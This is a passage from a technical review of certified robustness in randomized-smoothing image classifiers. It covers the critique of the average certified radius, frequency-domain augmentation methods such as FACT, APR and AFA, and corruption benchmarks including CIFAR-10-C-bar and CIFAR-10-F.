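The second objection is that the ACR gives more weight to improvements on easy images than on hard ones. Here p_A is the probability that the base classifier gives the correct class on a noisy copy of an image, so it can be below one half for a hard image. Above one half, the certified radius rises with p_A at a rate of σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The rate is about 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 37σ at 0.99 and over 1,000σ close to 1. With 100,000 samples, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, which is as much as an image gains when its p_A goes from 0 to 0.76. An image with p_A below one half adds zero to the ACR, so a training method can let p_A fall from 0.45 to 0.05 without changing the ACR.

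The extra radius is arguably a real gain, because an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change an answer certified to 3.0σ. Whether that gain is worth as much as certifying an image that previously had no certificate depends on the application. Chenhao Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns certain difficult faces.

To see whether training methods had shifted in this direction, they compared the leading ones on CIFAR-10 with 110-layer networks, using the inventors' trained models where available. These are their results for σ = 0.25, with certified accuracy at four radii.

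| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.486 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 32.4% |
| MACER | 0.529 | 78.7% | 68.3% | 55.9% | 40.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 73.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 47.5% |
| Noise consistency | 0.547 | 75.8% | 67.4% | 57.5% | 46.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 48.2% |

Every method with a higher ACR than Gaussian training classifies fewer images correctly. Noise consistency lowers accuracy by 5.5 points here, 4.6 at σ = 0.5 and 5.8 at σ = 1. The distributions of p_A show the same pattern, as the newer methods have more images with p_A near 1 but also more near 0 than Gaussian training does.

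The training gradients, which show how strongly each image influences updates to the network's parameters, support the same conclusion. At σ = 0.5, the average gradient of easy images (p_A above one half) was 0.45 times that of hard ones under Gaussian training, 0.78 times under noise consistency and 4.28 times under CAT-RS. CAT-RS also had the highest mACR of the seven methods that Jeong and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C.

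Chenhao Sun and colleagues then deliberately neglected hard images to get a high ACR. They started with Gaussian training and, partway through, discarded the training images with low p_A (9% of them at σ = 0.25 and 42% at σ = 1). They sampled the remaining images with larger approximate radii more often, and searched for noise of the same norm that would fool the network. On CIFAR-10, this gave the highest ACR at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and tied with CAT-RS at σ = 0.25, with a mean of 0.561 over three runs. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's ACR gains over Gaussian training.

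Their own ablation weakens the suggestion that raising the ACR must reduce accuracy on hard images. At σ = 0.25, discarding and resampling without the adversarial noise raised the ACR from 0.486 to 0.523, while accuracy stayed at 81.1%. The adversarial noise alone lowered accuracy to 76.7%. The ACR can therefore rise with or without a loss on hard images, and readers can't tell which has happened from the ACR alone. Even according to the critique, the field has made real progress at large radii.

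### What to report instead

For a fixed number of samples, Chenhao Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. When the number of samples varies, they recommend reporting the distribution of p_A, which gives the share of test images with a p_A of at least p, for every p. Readers can then calculate the certified accuracy for another sample count without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with only 100 samples and α = 0.01 requires a p_A of at least 0.81. With their own classifier, 31.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images reach that level, so this is the expected certified accuracy. Readers can also calculate the distribution above one half from older papers that published a full curve of certified accuracy.

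By their rule, one classifier is better than another only if its share is higher at every p from 0.5 to 1. This leaves many pairs unranked. At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS beats noise consistency and SmoothAdv, but no method beats Gaussian training, which is best for p between 0.5 and about 0.65. The rule also leaves out values of p below 0.5, as the ACR does, although the full distribution includes them. And it cannot compare classifiers with different σ, because the same p_A then gives different radii.

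There seems to be no published rebuttal, and practice since the critique is mixed. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports certified accuracy radius by radius. Its method uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ for each image and a second to classify the image. The guaranteed radius is the smaller of the radius within which the choice of σ provably stays the same and the radius certified for the classification. On CIFAR-10, the method had higher certified accuracy than an earlier multi-scale method at radius 0.5 (45.3% against 39.2%) but lower certified accuracy at radius 0 (70.5% against 76.5%), a trade-off that a single average would not have shown.

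Other recent papers also use certified accuracy at stated radii. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does so because a classifier that always predicts the majority class cannot score well unless its predictions are also correct. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.25. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) separates the number of certified predictions from their accuracy. Yet it allows σ to be chosen by the area under the certified accuracy curve, which for a classifier is the ACR. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* still claims a record ACR of 2.886 on handwritten digits, alongside its certified accuracies.

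### Wrong answers and smaller radii in fog

Splitting the ACR into accuracy and mean radius, as before, also helps to compare training methods. For the fog results of Jeong and colleagues, averaged over the five severities, the split is:

| Images and training | Accuracy | Mean radius of correct answers | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Gaussian noise | 76.6% | 0.55 | 0.424 |
| Fog, Gaussian noise | 52.4% | 0.38 | 0.197 |
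| Fog, noise consistency | 49.2% | 0.56 | 0.277 |

With Gaussian training, fog lowers both accuracy and the mean radius by 32%, which together produce the 54% loss in ACR. The true shrinkage in radius is probably larger than 32%, because the mean leaves out images that the model misclassifies under fog, and these tend to be the ones that had small radii.

With noise consistency, the classifier gets slightly fewer foggy images right, but the mean radius is about 50% larger. Losing the hardest images could alone raise the mean radius by about 7%, so most of the increase comes from wider voting margins on images the classifier still gets right. This is the pattern the critique describes, and it affects the reported improvements more than the reported losses. Fog clearly does damage by either measure, but noise consistency alone gives most of FourierMix's mACR gain on CIFAR-10-C, and that part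 of the gain is a poor guide to how many corrupted images the classifier gets right.

### Certified accuracy at a fixed radius

In their comparison with CROWN-IBP, Jiachen Sun and colleagues report certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25, which does not depend on the average certified radius. At σ = 0.25, this radius requires a p_A of about 0.845, so the score reflects the distribution of p_A at only that point. This score is useful here because noise consistency barely raises it. On clean images in the critique, noise consistency gains 0.7 points over Gaussian training at this radius, compared with 13.6 points at a radius of 0.75.

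| Network and training | Clean | High | Middle | Low | Low / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, Gaussian noise | 65.4% | 61.9% | 53.7% | 44.6% | 68% |
| ResNet-110, FourierMix | 69.2% | 66.8% | 61.9% | 52.2% | 75% |
| ResNet-18, Gaussian noise | 65.0% | 61.6% | 52.9% | 42.8% | 66% |
| ResNet-18, FourierMix | 67.8% | 62.5% | 58.5% | 46.2% | 68% |

The main finding also holds for certified accuracy, so the weakness on low-frequency corruptions is not a product of averaging the radii. The three frequency groups keep their order in every row, and the 110-layer network with Gaussian training loses 32% of its certified accuracy on low-frequency corruptions, close to its 35% loss in ACR.

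FourierMix also leads in certified accuracy, but by less than in ACR. For the 110-layer network, its relative gain over all fifteen corruptions is 13% in certified accuracy and 27% in mACR. On low-frequency corruptions, the gain is 17% in certified accuracy and 28% in ACR. Each test set has 500 images, so certified accuracy on one set has a standard error of about two percentage points. The 3.8-point gain on clean images is therefore less certain than the 7.6-point gain on low-frequency corruptions, which is averaged over 25 test sets.

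These figures cannot show how much of the gain is due to the Fourier operations. The comparison does not include noise consistency alone or AugMix, and it does not specify which consistency penalty was used with FourierMix.

For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Jiachen Sun and colleagues report only the ACR on corrupted images. They deliberately left out plain accuracy because their subject was certified robustness. This makes the ACR of 0.013 on foggy ImageNet images hard to interpret. It could mean that 1.3% of the images are classified correctly with an average radius of 1, or 13% with an average radius of 0.1. The first classifier would be useless in fog, while the second would classify some images correctly but have almost no protection against an attacker.

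Nobody appears to have published the distribution of p_A on corrupted images, and the critique tested only clean ones. It is therefore unknown whether FourierMix helps with the hardest corrupted images or mostly enlarges the radii of images that were already classified correctly, as noise consistency does in fog. Certification already runs 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the network, so recording how many are classified correctly, including for images where the vote is wrong, would be enough to find out.

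## Which other frequency-domain augmentations have been proposed?

FourierMix randomly changes the amplitudes and phases of one image at a time. Other methods take amplitudes from a second image, add waves to an image, or train separate networks for high and low frequencies. Nearly all the evidence for these other methods is ordinary, uncertified accuracy. FACT seems to be the only one of them with published certified radii on corrupted images, and its radii were smaller than FourierMix's.

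### Amplitudes from another image

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, designed FACT for networks that must recognize objects in a style of image they have never seen. The idea is that phase identifies the object, while amplitude mostly records low-level properties that vary with style. FACT pairs each training image x with a second image x′ and mixes their amplitudes:

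Â = (1 − λ)A(x) + λA(x′),

where λ is random between 0 and a chosen maximum. The inverse transform combines Â with the phase of x, and the new image keeps the label of x.

FACT's training objective adds a consistency penalty to the classification losses on the original and altered images. The penalty uses a "teacher", a slow-moving average of the network being trained. It penalizes differences between the network's prediction for either version of an image and the teacher's prediction for the other version.

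The main test used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Xu and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. With an 18-layer residual network, FACT raised average accuracy from 79.9% to 84.5%. Accuracy on sketches rose from 69.5% to 79.2%, while accuracy on photographs fell slightly. Amplitude mixing without the consistency penalty reached 83.4%, and the penalty without mixing reached 82.7%, so the penalty accounts for much of the gain, as it does with FourierMix. Mixing also did better than replacing all the amplitudes (82.8%) or only the low-frequency ones (82.3%).

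In a later comparison, *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* (2023) found that FACT and plain amplitude mixing gave little improvement over ordinary training, even when the network's parameters were averaged over the course of training. The paper reports a significant improvement from its own method, which generates new amplitudes adversarially instead of taking them from other images.

*Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to common corruptions. In one example, an image has the phase of a revolver and the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle. People see a revolver, but an ordinary network classifies the image as a jigsaw puzzle. To make networks rely more on phase, the method replaces the amplitudes completely, in two ways. APR-P uses the amplitudes of another training image. APR-S makes two randomly altered versions of one image and combines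 the amplitudes of one with the phase of the other. The label always comes from the image that supplies the phase, and training uses only the ordinary classification loss.

Using both, which they call APR-SP, gave an average error of 10.0% on CIFAR-10-C across four network designs, compared with 12.5% for AugMix and 29.0% for ordinary training. For ImageNet-C they report the mean corruption error (mCE), which expresses the error under each of fifteen corruptions as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, an early image network, and averages the results. APR-SP lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 65.0, and AugMix lowered it to 68.4. APR-SP's largest lead over AugMix was in fog, where it cut the relative error from 75 to 49, while AugMix cut it to 67. APR-SP gave no improvement under zoom blur.

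The result in fog may come from changes in contrast, a cause Chen and colleagues do not discuss. The amplitudes at all frequencies except zero determine an image's contrast, because their squares add up to the squared deviations of the pixels from their mean. An image that takes its amplitudes from a low-contrast photograph therefore becomes a low-contrast image. FourierMix does not have this effect, because it uses a separate random factor for each frequency. The results for the two versions of APR fit this explanation. APR-P, which uses a second photograph, lowered the relative error to 55 in fog and 58 under reduced contrast, while APR-S lowered it only to 62 and 70.

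Chen and colleagues also found that combining APR-SP with a fast form of adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 43.2% to 45.7%. They did not provide a certificate for this robustness.

A more recent method, *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), sets the amount of mixing separately for each frequency. It calculates how strongly the classification loss responds to each amplitude of a training image and, where the response is stronger, replaces more of the amplitude with that of a second image. It then blends in an ordinary pixel-by-pixel mixture of the two images to restore lost detail. The second image comes from the setting where the network will be used, so the method needs unlabelled images from there and cannot prepare a network for an unforeseen corruption.

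On Galaxy10, a test of galaxy classification across telescopes, D-GAP reached 83.4%, compared with 74.1% for the best earlier general-purpose method. On tumour images from other hospitals, it reached 96.4%, compared with 92.2%. The gradient accounts for only part of the improvement. Replacing it with a fixed mask that mixed only low frequencies still gave 80.5% on Galaxy10, and a high-frequency mask gave 79.5%. The low-frequency mask was the best fixed mask on all four of the study's real-world datasets. With the extra gradient calculation, each training step took 3.7 times as long as in ordinary training.

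### Added waves

Yin and colleagues used Fourier heat maps to show that a single added wave can mislead an ordinary network, so one remedy is to train on such waves. Soklaski and colleagues add random waves to AugMix's set of operations and keep its consistency penalty. This lowered the error from 10.9% to 9.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 36.3% to 34.8% on CIFAR-100-C. Using waves as the only operation gave an error of 18.1% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 27.0% for ordinary training.

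The gain against waves was much larger. With the most harmful single wave of norm 4, the AugMix network misclassified 90% of CIFAR-10 images, no better than guessing. Training with waves reduced this to 44%, even though no training wave had a norm above 2.

At the highest severity of CIFAR-100-C, adding waves improved accuracy by more than ten points for some noise and digital corruptions, but lowered it for reduced contrast and impulse noise. Robustness to waves of every frequency therefore did not make models robust to reduced contrast. This fits the view that fog does separate damage by reducing contrast. Soklaski and colleagues also question whether robustness to waves in one part of the spectrum reliably predicts robustness to corruptions made up of those waves.

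*Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) treats images with added waves as a separate kind of data. Its method, Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA), adds a different wave to each colour channel. Each wave has a random frequency and direction, and its strength is drawn from an exponential distribution, so most waves are fairly weak but a few are very strong. In a sensitivity test, robustness improved most when the waves had average norms of 10 to 15, far outside any certified radius at σ = 0.25.

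Such images look unnatural, with stripes across the whole picture, and they distort the statistics that a network uses to rescale its internal signals. AFA therefore gives the network a second set of rescaling layers for these images, while all other parameters are shared. The training loss is

L = ½ [CE(main) + CE(wave)],

where CE is the ordinary classification loss, computed once for the normal training images and once for those with waves. There is no consistency penalty, which saves computation.

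AFA raised an 18-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 73.7% to 88.2%, or to 83.3% without the second set of layers. On ImageNet-C, ordinary training gave 32.9%, waves alone 33.3% and the full method 35.9%, so almost all of the gain came from the second set of layers. A 50-layer network improved more, from 39.2% to 46.2%, and also became slightly more accurate on clean images. AFA combines well with other augmentations. Adding it to PRIME, which uses random transformations of space, colour and frequency, raised the 50-layer network's accuracy from 49.2% to 53.9%.

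Vaish and colleagues also report that AFA beats APR-SP on ImageNet-C, with an mCE of 68.0 against 72.7. But their APR-SP network was only 71.9% accurate on clean images. Chen and colleagues reported 75.6% clean accuracy for their own APR-SP network and an mCE of 65.0, which is better than AFA's. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on which APR-SP training run is used.

### Noise scaled to the image's own spectrum

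A 2023 method for driving images classifies corruptions by how much they change each frequency relative to the image's own spectrum. Photographs are weak at high frequencies, so a small absolute change there is a large relative one. By this measure, all fifteen standard corruptions, including fog and reduced contrast, count as high-frequency disturbances. The method therefore converts the image to a format that separates brightness from colour, then adds noise to the high-frequency components in proportion to their amplitude.

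This resembles the amplitude step of FourierMix, which also scales its noise to the image but covers every frequency. The reported improvements are on corrupted CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet images and in road tests. These tests measure ordinary performance, so they do not show which of the two choices is better for certificates.

### Separate networks for high and low frequencies

Training on noise tends to improve robustness to high-frequency corruptions but reduce it for fog. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox avoid this trade-off by training two networks and averaging their predictions. Both networks first train with strong general augmentation. The low-frequency expert then trains further on images with altered contrast, and the high-frequency expert on images with Gaussian noise and blur.

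The high-frequency expert also has an extra penalty on the output of its first layer. This output is a set of maps, and the penalty for each map x is its total variation,

TV(x) = Σ (|x(i,j+1) − x(i,j)| + |x(i+1,j) − x(i,j)|),

the sum of the differences between neighbouring values. It discourages the first layer from reacting erratically to fine detail. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, adding the penalty to AugMix reduced the average error under corruption from 40.9% to 35.9%, but increased the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8%.

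The low-frequency expert is more informative about fog. Yin and colleagues had found that training on low-frequency noise made a network worse in fog. Training on altered contrast instead improved results in fog, frost and changed brightness, without worsening them on clean images. This supports the view that loss of contrast is a large part of the problem with fog.

On the full ImageNet-C, the two experts reached an mCE of 47.9, compared with 51.9 for a pair of networks with the same general augmentation but no specialization. On real traffic photographs, the error fell from 19.0% to 17.7% in fog and from 13.5% to 10.6% in snow. Splitting the augmentations between two networks explains little of the improvement. On the 100-class test, two identical networks trained on noise, blur and contrast together had an average error under corruption of 29.0%. Splitting these augmentations between two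 experts lowered it to 28.4%, and adding the total-variation penalty lowered it to 25.9%.

### FACT with certificates

Jiachen Sun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with FACT's amplitude mixing and the same augmentation consistency penalty they used for AugMix and FourierMix, then certified it. The table lists the result alongside their other results at σ = 0.25.

| Training | Clean ACR | mACR | High | Middle | Low |
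|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACT, augmentation consistency | 0.503 | 0.410 | 0.478 | 0.406 | 0.345 |
| AugMix, augmentation consistency | 0.518 | 0.430 | 0.496 | 0.436 | 0.357 |
| FourierMix, augmentation consistency | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.375 |
| Noise consistency only | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 |

FourierMix has an 8% higher mACR than FACT and leads in every frequency group, with its largest lead on mid-frequency corruptions. AugMix, which does not use the Fourier transform, also beats FACT. Noise consistency, which only adds Gaussian noise to the images, matches FACT on low-frequency corruptions and beats it on the others. This last comparison is not entirely fair to FACT, which was trained with Gaussian noise on only half the images.

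They attribute FACT's lower scores to its lack of control over spectral coverage, since its changes depend on which two images are mixed. That may be right, but the test cannot isolate this effect because FourierMix also changes phases, rotates and shears images, and averages several altered copies. Any of these could explain its higher scores. FACT was also designed to mix styles as different as photographs and sketches, while CIFAR-10 contains only photographs. The published figures for FACT are group averages, so they do not show whether borrowing contrast from other images helped in fog.

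### Why better accuracy may not mean larger certificates

Reducing error on corrupted images does not necessarily improve certified robustness. AugMix more than halved the error of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10-C, yet its mACR in the table is slightly below that of noise consistency alone. A base classifier has to recognize corrupted images under heavy Gaussian noise almost every time. At σ = 0.25, a certified radius of 0.5 requires the correct answer on 97.7% of the noisy copies.

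The smoothing noise also masks part of what an augmentation changes. By a rough calculation, if a CIFAR-sized image has pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25 and power that falls as 1/f², its amplitude equals the noise amplitude at about seven cycles across the image and is half the noise amplitude at fourteen. A 30% change to a component at fourteen cycles is then only about 15% of the noise at that frequency, so the base classifier can learn little from it. Changes proportional to the image's spectrum therefore matter mainly at low frequencies.

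By contrast, a strong single wave of norm 10 has all its strength at one frequency and stands out clearly from the noise. However, smoothed classifiers already handle high-frequency waves well. AFA improved ordinary networks mostly at middle and high frequencies, so part of its benefit would probably duplicate that of noise training.

The two-expert method would need retraining before it could be certified. The theorem allows the base classifier to be an averaged pair of networks, but every vote would be on a heavily noised input, which the low-frequency expert isn't specifically trained to handle.

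By this reasoning, the best methods to test for certified robustness are those that alter low frequencies or contrast, such as APR-P and contrast training. They could raise p_A in fog, but they could not remove the limit that reduced contrast places on the certified radius.

### Robust inputs and fragile features

Augmentation may also protect a network against changes to its input without protecting it against changes to its internal feature maps. Kashyap (2026), in *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation*, tested this on networks that outline polyps in medical images, scoring them with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. For one network, removing high frequencies from the input lowered the score by 6.2% without Fourier augmentation and by 1.1% with it. Removing them from the network's internal feature maps lowered the score by 73.2%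 in both cases.

The contrast is striking, but it comes from only one network, one training run and 62 test images, and Kashyap does not describe the augmentation in detail. On images of skin lesions, filtering the features of the same type of network lowered performance by only 10.3%. Filtering features is also artificial, because fog or blur affects the internal layers only through the input. The result shows that robustness at the input does not guarantee robust features, but it does not show that fragile features cause errors on real corruptions.

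In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the output of successive layers of a 50-layer network and compared their accuracy on clean and corrupted images. AugMix and two other training methods narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy in the deep layers but barely changed it in the shallow ones. Freezing the shallow layers early in training, without any special augmentation, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%.

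Changes to the shallow layers may therefore bring gains that augmentation does not, which would also fit the success of the total-variation penalty on the first layer. It is uncertain whether this applies to smoothed classifiers, because training on Gaussian noise changes a network's first-layer filters, and neither Kashyap nor Yang and colleagues tested a network with smoothing.

### The methods side by side

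Other methods reach higher accuracy than frequency augmentations on the small corruption benchmarks. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C by training on computer-generated images and on images repainted in other styles. Vaish and colleagues' best CIFAR-10-C result for AFA is 91.4%, which they reached by combining it with PRIME. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), in its review of the field, still cites methods from 2023 and 2024 as examples of frequency-domain mixing.

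The table's accuracy column compares training without each method to training with the full method. The tests and networks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it changes | Training loss | Accuracy | Certified on corruptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | Mixes in another image's amplitudes | Classification and teacher consistency | PACS: 79.9% to 84.5% | Yes, mACR 0.410 with a different penalty |
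| APR-SP | Replaces all amplitudes | Classification | CIFAR-10-C: 71.0% to 90.0% | None reported |
| D-GAP | Mixes amplitudes most where the network is sensitive | Classification | Galaxy10: 54.3% to 83.4% | None reported |
| AugMix with waves | Adds a wave to AugMix's operations | Classification and augmentation consistency | CIFAR-10-C: 73.0% to 90.1% | None reported |
| AFA | Adds a wave to each colour channel | Two classification losses | CIFAR-10-C: 73.7% to 88.2% | None reported |
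| Frequency-biased experts | Trains one network on noise and blur, one on contrast | Classification, augmentation consistency and total variation | ImageNet-C: mCE from 76.7 to 47.9 (lower is better) | None reported |

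## How do benchmarks test corruptions from different frequency bands?

Most of the evidence that smoothed classifiers fail on low-frequency corruptions comes from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, whose corruptions were not chosen by frequency. Researchers have since built a second pair of test sets that differ from the first as much as possible, and a third collection that concentrates noise in one frequency band at a time. Some training methods do well on one of these benchmarks but badly on another.

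### How ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C were made

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote a program for each of the fifteen corruptions and applied each one at five severities to the ImageNet validation images. They produced CIFAR-10-C in the same way. Most of the programs imitate effects that occur in real photographs. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, defocus blur from an out-of-focus lens, and pixelation from enlarging a small image. Where possible, the programs include random variation, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

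The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to draw clouds and terrain. It starts with a few widely spaced values, fills the points between them with averages plus a random offset, and shrinks the offset at each finer scale. The haze is therefore strong in broad patches and weak in fine detail, so it is a low-frequency pattern.

Besides the mean corruption error (mCE), Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a score that counts only the errors a corruption adds to those on clean images. From AlexNet to the 50-layer residual network, the mCE improved from 100 to 76.7, but the second score worsened, which suggests that robustness declined. The mACR is ambiguous in the same way, since a method can raise it just by raising the ACR on clean images.

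The fifteen corruptions cover the spectrum only roughly. Some, such as the blurs, fall into different frequency groups depending on the method of analysis, and corruptions in the same group can have opposite effects. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained an ImageNet network partly to imitate one built for event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. JPEG compression and pixelation are both in the high-frequency group, but their network kept a larger share of its accuracy than an ordinary network did under heavy JPEG compression and a smaller share under heavy pixelation, which breaks up edges.

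### A second set, chosen to differ

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suspected that some augmentations do well on these benchmarks because they happen to resemble the corruptions. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces an effect much like motion blur. In a test on CIFAR-10, geometric augmentations of this kind greatly improved accuracy under motion blur without any motion-blurred training images, while colour augmentations did not help.

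To measure similarity, they passed altered images through an ordinary network and recorded the average change each alteration caused in the last hidden layer's output. Two alterations are similar if they cause similar changes. An augmentation method produces many random alterations, so they compared each corruption with the closest of 100,000 samples. They used the closest sample rather than the average because a network can learn to handle a corruption from a few similar training images.

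They then trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine common image operations. For twelve of the fifteen corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6, so augmentations closer to a corruption generally gave fewer errors on it. The exceptions were brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Mintun and colleagues built the new sets from 30 candidate corruptions. They sampled 100,000 sets of ten on which an ordinary network had nearly the same average error as on the original benchmark. They then kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from the original fifteen. The resulting benchmarks are CIFAR-10-C̄ and ImageNet-C̄. CIFAR-10-C̄ includes brown noise (which is strongest at low frequencies), checkerboard, ripple, sparkles and chromatic aberration. ImageNet-C̄ has a partly different list.

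The table gives error rates for ordinary networks without certificates. Patch Gaussian is an augmentation that adds Gaussian noise to square patches of an image.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C̄ | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.0% | 27.1% | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.3% | 56.6% |
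| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment on both original sets but loses to it on both new ones. Standard training does equally well on the old and new sets, so the new sets are not simply harder. Five other ImageNet models that did not rely mainly on augmentation also were not consistently worse on the new sets.

The new ranking also depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. If ImageNet-C̄ had left out two of its ten corruptions, checkerboard and a noise made of scattered dark pixels, the errors would have been 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, barely lower than the 57.4% for standard training.

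### Certificates on the second set

Jiachen Sun and colleagues certified their classifiers on the new sets as well. The values below are mACRs.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C̄ | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 0.314 | 0.256 | 0.266 |
| AutoAugment alone | 0.372 | 0.304 | – | – |
| Noise consistency | 0.439 | 0.393 | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| AugMix, HCR | 0.437 | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.378 |
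| FourierMix, augmentation consistency | 0.444 | 0.397 | 0.399 | 0.413 |
| FourierMix, HCR | 0.460 | 0.419 | 0.397 | 0.411 |

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-C̄ are equally hard for an ordinary network, but CIFAR-10-C̄ is harder for a smoothed one. With Gaussian training, the mACR is 21% below the clean ACR on CIFAR-10-C and 32% below it on CIFAR-10-C̄. Sun and colleagues found that most of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C̄ are concentrated at low and middle frequencies, which would explain the larger drop. The ImageNet versions of the two benchmarks give similar results. ImageNet-C already includes fog and reduced contrast, which leave almost no certified radius.

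AutoAugment without a consistency penalty scores higher than Gaussian training on CIFAR-10-C (0.372 vs. 0.363) but lower on CIFAR-10-C̄ (0.304 vs. 0.314). Sun and colleagues attribute the reversal to AutoAugment's limited spectral diversity and to the overlap between its operations and the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. The results for individual corruptions support the overlap explanation. AutoAugment gains most under defocus blur and reduced contrast, the two corruptions that Mintun and colleagues had identified as similar to its operations. Together they account for almost two fifths of its lead on CIFAR-10-C.

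The loss on the new set, however, comes from one corruption, ripple, which warps the image in waves. Under ripple, AutoAugment has an ACR of 0.248 and Gaussian training 0.365. Over the other nine corruptions the two are level, at 0.310 and 0.309, so the loss is weak evidence for a general claim about spectral diversity. The weakness under ripple does not seem to be an accident of one training run, because ripple was also the only one of the ten corruptions on which AutoAugment made the ordinary networks of Mintun and colleagues worse. Adding a consistency penalty to the smoothed classifier raised its ACR under ripple to 0.402, so the weakness can be fixed.

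FourierMix with HCR has the highest ACR on all ten corruptions of CIFAR-10-C̄. Its lead over Gaussian training is 33%, compared with 27% on the original set. Noise consistency alone again provides about three quarters of this gain.

Rankings also change among networks without certificates. Sun and colleagues tested three of the most accurate CIFAR-10-C models from a public leaderboard on other sets and on single types of corruption, and no model was best in every test.

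### How CIFAR-10-F is built

A benchmark that is meant to reveal spectral bias should control the frequency of its corruptions directly. Sun and colleagues built two such sets, CIFAR-10-F and CIFAR-100-F, by adding artificial noise to the test images. A Fourier heat map perturbs an image with one wave at a time, while this noise contains many waves around a chosen centre frequency f_c. For each test image the method has four steps:

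1. Give the noise an amplitude at every frequency f, where f = √(u² + v²) for a wave with u cycles across the image and v down it:

   P(f) · r / (|f − f_c| + 1)^α.

2. Give each wave a random phase between 0° and 360°.
3. Invert the Fourier transform to get a noise image.
4. Scale the noise to a norm of 8, 10 or 12 and add it to the test image.

P(f) is the clean image's amplitude at that frequency, kept between a lower and an upper limit, so the noise is stronger at frequencies where the image has a larger amplitude. The factor r is random and lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

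A larger exponent α concentrates the noise more tightly around the centre frequency f_c. Three steps away from f_c, the weight is 1/(3 + 1)^α, which is 1/2 at α = 0.5, 1/4 at α = 1, 1/16 at α = 2 and 1/64 at α = 3. With three norms, four exponents and sixteen centre frequencies, CIFAR-10-F has 3 × 4 × 16 = 192 test sets.

These are strong corruptions. A norm of 8 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image changes each value by about 0.14, or 37 grey levels out of 255, and a norm of 12 changes each by about 55 levels. Both norms are far larger than the largest certifiable radius of 0.95, so each noisy image needs its own certificate.

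The centre frequency describes the noise well only when α is large. For a rough calculation, we can assume that P(f) falls as 1/f, as amplitude does in photographs. With f_c = 16 and α = 0.5, a wave with one cycle has an amplitude of 1/4 and a wave with sixteen cycles has 1/16, so the lowest frequency is four times as strong as the centre frequency. With α = 3, the centre frequency is 256 times as strong as the lowest. The limits on P(f) could reduce the problem at small α, though Sun and colleagues do not give their values. The sets with α = 2 and α = 3 are still the better test of single bands.

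The test sets' sixteen centres also all lie at or below a frequency of 16, but diagonal waves on a 32-by-32 grid reach √(16² + 16²), or about 22.6. About a fifth of all the waves, including the finest checkerboard, have frequencies above 16.

### Results by frequency

Sun and colleagues plotted ACR against centre frequency for each α. At α = 2 and α = 3, where the noise is most concentrated, the curves dip at low to middle frequencies. This agrees with the heat maps, and loss of contrast cannot be the cause in either case.

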